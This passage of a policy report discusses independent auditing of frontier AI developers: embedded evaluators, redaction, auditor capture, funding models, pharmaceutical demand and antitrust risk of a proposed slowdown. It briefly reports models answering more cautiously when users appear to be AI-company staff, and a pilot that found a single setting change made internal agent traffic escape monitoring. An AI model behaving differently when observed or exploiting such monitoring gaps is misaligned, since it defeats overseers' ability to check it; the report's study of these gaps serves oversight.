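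Quick benchmarks could miss a new problem, as the standard tests for valsartan missed its impurity, and the developer makes the comparison itself. Deployers could safely accept this kind of reuse for a minor update if an outsider occasionally ran the full evaluation on a model that the developer had declared similarly safe. Any unexpected result would show that the quick tests were inadequate.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and may demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can use this power when a developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026.

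### Promises of embedded access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic would give outsiders lasting access to its safety practices. These embedded evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

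Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by also committing to give independent evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. These were all public statements, and a company can withdraw one without breaking any audit law.

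On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, whose organisations could gain work and influence if developers agree. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the developer, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
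- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding must be secure even if they reach them.
- Access should match that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

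The Forum's terms on redaction are stricter than Amodei's. Redaction would have to follow a time-limited process and protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The list omits legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The difference could matter after an incident, because some of the most revealing documents may become privileged if a developer asks its lawyers to run the investigation.

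Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published more detailed recommendations the same month. They want embedded evaluators to begin with three subjects: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents can do and access, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. These subjects are hard to examine from outside. In the March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

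The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least quarterly. The developer would have to explain any refusal to give the evaluator access. It could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction materially affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board and eventually to a government body. The developer would also publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. These last steps would provide much of the follow-up that the Belfer Center found missing from AI evaluation.

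Charnock and colleagues also suggest exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication, to reassure developers worried about their reputation. These clauses would undermine the paper's recommendations, because a developer could publish the favourable quarterly reports and leave before an unfavourable one. If a scheme has such clauses, it should at least announce the date of any withdrawal.

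### Objections to embedding

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors would become part of the company. He said they would have badges and desks, join staff for drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who were almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

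This worry has some statistical support, since recall risk at medical device plants rose as the same FDA investigator kept returning. Moore and colleagues found no significant extra bias from getting to know a client, but their experiment involved only a few minutes' contact, which is very different from months in the same office.

Charnock and colleagues propose waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor of the developer, mainly to protect trade secrets. A waiting period before evaluators could join the developer itself would do more to prevent capture. US law already imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners before they can work for a bank they supervised. Continuous assessment also makes rotation more important, because the evaluators never leave. A developer could host teams from two organisations and replace half of each team every year, so that each team always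 included both people who knew the systems and people who were new to them.

Chiodo also objected to redaction, saying that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since publishing an unpatched flaw in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade the system. Edwards objected more precisely that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons. Amodei's promise not to remove findings that are merely unfavourable does not settle who decides when a finding is both unfavourable and proprietary. A neutral reviewer who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions would be a better safeguard than the developer's word. Evaluators could also publish the number and subject of the redactions they disputed.

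Access may also fail to produce usable evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Chiodo argued that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because auditors primarily need access to people. Both the Forum and Charnock and colleagues include staff interviews in their terms, while the Illinois Act mentions only materials. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to measure, a more basic problem that better access will not fix.

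Models may also behave differently for insiders. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks under different user identities. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses a staff account could see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Embedded evaluators should therefore repeat some tests through ordinary accounts. Chiodo recommends sampling how models behave when nothing signals that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples do not help evaluators anticipate new problems. Evaluators can use samples to check known risks and designed tests to look for new ones.

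According to Chiodo, an audit team also needs an expert for every role in the development team. Hardly any organisation could audit a frontier developer by that standard. METR's pilot at Anthropic suggests the standard is too strict, because one person found real faults in a narrowly defined system. But one person could not have covered the whole company, so an audit report should list where the team lacked expertise as well as where it lacked access.

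Developers object that embedded evaluators may overhear trade secrets and that their notes may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, supervised visits and agreed procedures for legal demands. They add that evaluators bound by strict waiting periods before joining a rival could leak less than employees, who may be able to join one immediately. Their recommendations do not fully solve the problem that voluntary schemes leave companies that join more exposed than those that refuse. Only a requirement that applies to every large developer would remove that disadvantage, and the Illinois requirement covers a narrower kind of audit.

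### Demand from drug companies and other customers

Customers could make access a condition of buying, particularly where their own regulators hold them responsible for their suppliers. European banks must already obtain audit rights over technology that supports critical functions. Drug manufacturers may soon face firmer rules too.

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft revision of Annex 11, the part of the GMP rules that covers computer systems. Under the current version, drug makers should decide whether to audit a supplier based on a risk assessment. Under the draft, a drug maker that relies on a vendor's testing or operation of a system would have to audit or thoroughly assess the vendor, in proportion to the risk. The drug maker would check whether the vendor's procedures and documents were good enough to use instead of repeating the work. It would remain fully responsible.

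This would create demand for audits of software suppliers, including AI vendors, without requiring every drug maker to visit every supplier. A drug maker could also satisfy the draft with a thorough assessment short of an audit. If a powerful developer refused visits, many drug makers would probably choose that option and send a questionnaire.

A new Annex 22, published for comment at the same time, would set rules for AI in drug manufacturing. It covers models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. Drug makers would have to define a model's intended use, set acceptance criteria and test the model on data kept separate from its training data. Under the draft, they should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They could use them to help with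 less critical work if a qualified person took responsibility for the output.

The draft would therefore create less demand for audits of frontier developers than of other AI developers, because it keeps frontier models out of the tasks that most justify an audit. In 2026, European regulators were reconsidering the restriction on generative AI. If the final annex allowed these models in critical tasks, drug makers would need evidence about how the developers test and change them, and many would need the same evidence from the same few companies. Rx-360 could then match sponsors for an audit of an AI developer, much as it does for an audit of an ingredient supplier.

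No group of customers has publicly announced a joint audit of a frontier model provider. Drug makers are promising first sponsors of one because they already employ auditors, know how to split the cost, and have regulators who will ask to see the report. But their audit would focus on version control, data integrity and notice of changes, and would probably leave out the developer's unreleased models.

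### Who should pay

Paying auditors and choosing them are separate powers, and a scheme can give them to different parties.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Simple, and already the model in Illinois | A critical auditor may lose the next contract |
| Deployers | The sponsors | Users set the scope | Each may wait for others to pay |
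| An insurer | The insurer | Its own money is at risk | It has little reason to study losses it does not cover |
| All developers, through a levy | A public body or an independent scheme | Funding survives a bad report | It needs a law and may face political pressure |
| A regulator's pool, at a fixed fee | The regulator | Auditors have no reason to please the developer | The regulator must be competent and honest |

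Illinois and California both let the developer pay the auditor as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This prevents an open bribe, but the auditor can still hope for repeat business. In Short and colleagues' factory data, payment by the audited party appears to do only modest harm when customers control the other arrangements. Deployers or a regulator could therefore let a developer pay if they chose the auditor and fixed the fee.

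Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits because they pay when they underestimate a risk, but they pay only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million would bear only 5% of the loss from an accident that caused $10 billion of damage, so it will spend too little on preventing the largest accidents. It may also keep the audit report to itself, since knowing a client's true risk gives it an advantage over rival insurers. Trout and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insuring AI agents on a large scale will require shared industry infrastructure for pricing risks. Joint audits could be part of that infrastructure if insurers agreed to pool the reports.

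The Illinois Act already requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the state's cost of administering the Act. This levy does not pay for audits, but a legislature could fund them the same way. For example, auditing ten developers at $1 million each and repeating a fifth of the work would cost $12 million a year. Each developer would pay $1.2 million if the cost were split equally, but a developer with 40% of the group's total revenue would pay $4.8 million if it were split by revenue. Under such a levy, no developer could save money by refusing an audit or threaten an auditor's income by complaining about the audit.

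Legislators could combine the levy with a regulator's pool, in which the regulator assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee. The Gujarat experiment supports this combination better than any other, although researchers, not the plants, supplied the money. A pool would also meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators remain funded after unflattering findings. However, a government that disliked the findings could cut the budget or replace the people at the regulator who assign auditors, so the scheme would need a fixed formula for the levy and published rules for assignment.

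Until a legislature acts, having deployers jointly pay for audits is the most practical alternative to having the developer pay, because sponsors can begin with a contract.

### Antitrust and the proposed slowdown

Amodei's proposal combined independent scrutiny of each developer with a slower pace of development across the industry. Antitrust law treats the two very differently. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow AI, based on the companies' own public statements.

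Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, which is government permission to cooperate without the usual legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements are now part of the case, and the plaintiffs can present Altman's reply as willingness to coordinate without permission. The companies can answer that Amodei asked for a waiver because no agreement existed, and that Altman meant safety work a company can do alone.

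Much will depend on whether the plaintiffs can show an agreement. Under US law, companies that independently reach the same decision do not violate the Sherman Act, even if each knows what the others are doing. Public statements can still be evidence that competitors invited one another to cooperate. If one developer postpones a training run on its own, the delay is easier to defend because it is a business decision that rivals are free to exploit.

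A joint audit by deployers differs from an agreed slowdown among developers. In a joint audit, the deployers, as customers, share the cost of information about a supplier, and each then decides separately whether to buy. No developer promises to produce less. FTC staff accepted similar reasoning about Rx-360 in 2010, largely because members kept their purchasing decisions separate. In an agreed slowdown, competing suppliers would limit what they offer, and customers could end up with fewer or worse products. The companies might have excellent safety reasons, but US courts have generally been reluctant to accept safety as a justification when competitors agree to restrict competition.

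Besides a boycott by deployers, an audit scheme could still break competition law in other ways. Developers might jointly promise not to release a model until the same auditor approved it. An auditor who works for several developers could pass one developer's launch dates or plans for computing power to another, even by accident. Separate teams, delayed publication of commercial details and a rule against discussing one developer with another would reduce that risk.

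Verifying a slowdown is the hardest case. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to help show that a slowdown was real, and Charnock and colleagues list compliance with future "pacing commitments" among the things evaluators might check. An evaluator can check one company's promise to the public without creating an agreement between companies. But if competitors have agreed to slow down, an evaluator who reports on whether each is complying helps them enforce the agreement. A shared audit scheme should keep its safety work separate from any check on the industry's pace unless the government grants a waiver or requires the slowdown by law.

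The same caution applies when competitors write the standards. California's SB 813 requires working groups, convened by a state agency, that include engineers from rival AI companies. The groups can discuss how to test a monitoring system or what an auditor should record without discussing prices, release dates or how quickly any company intends to train its next model.
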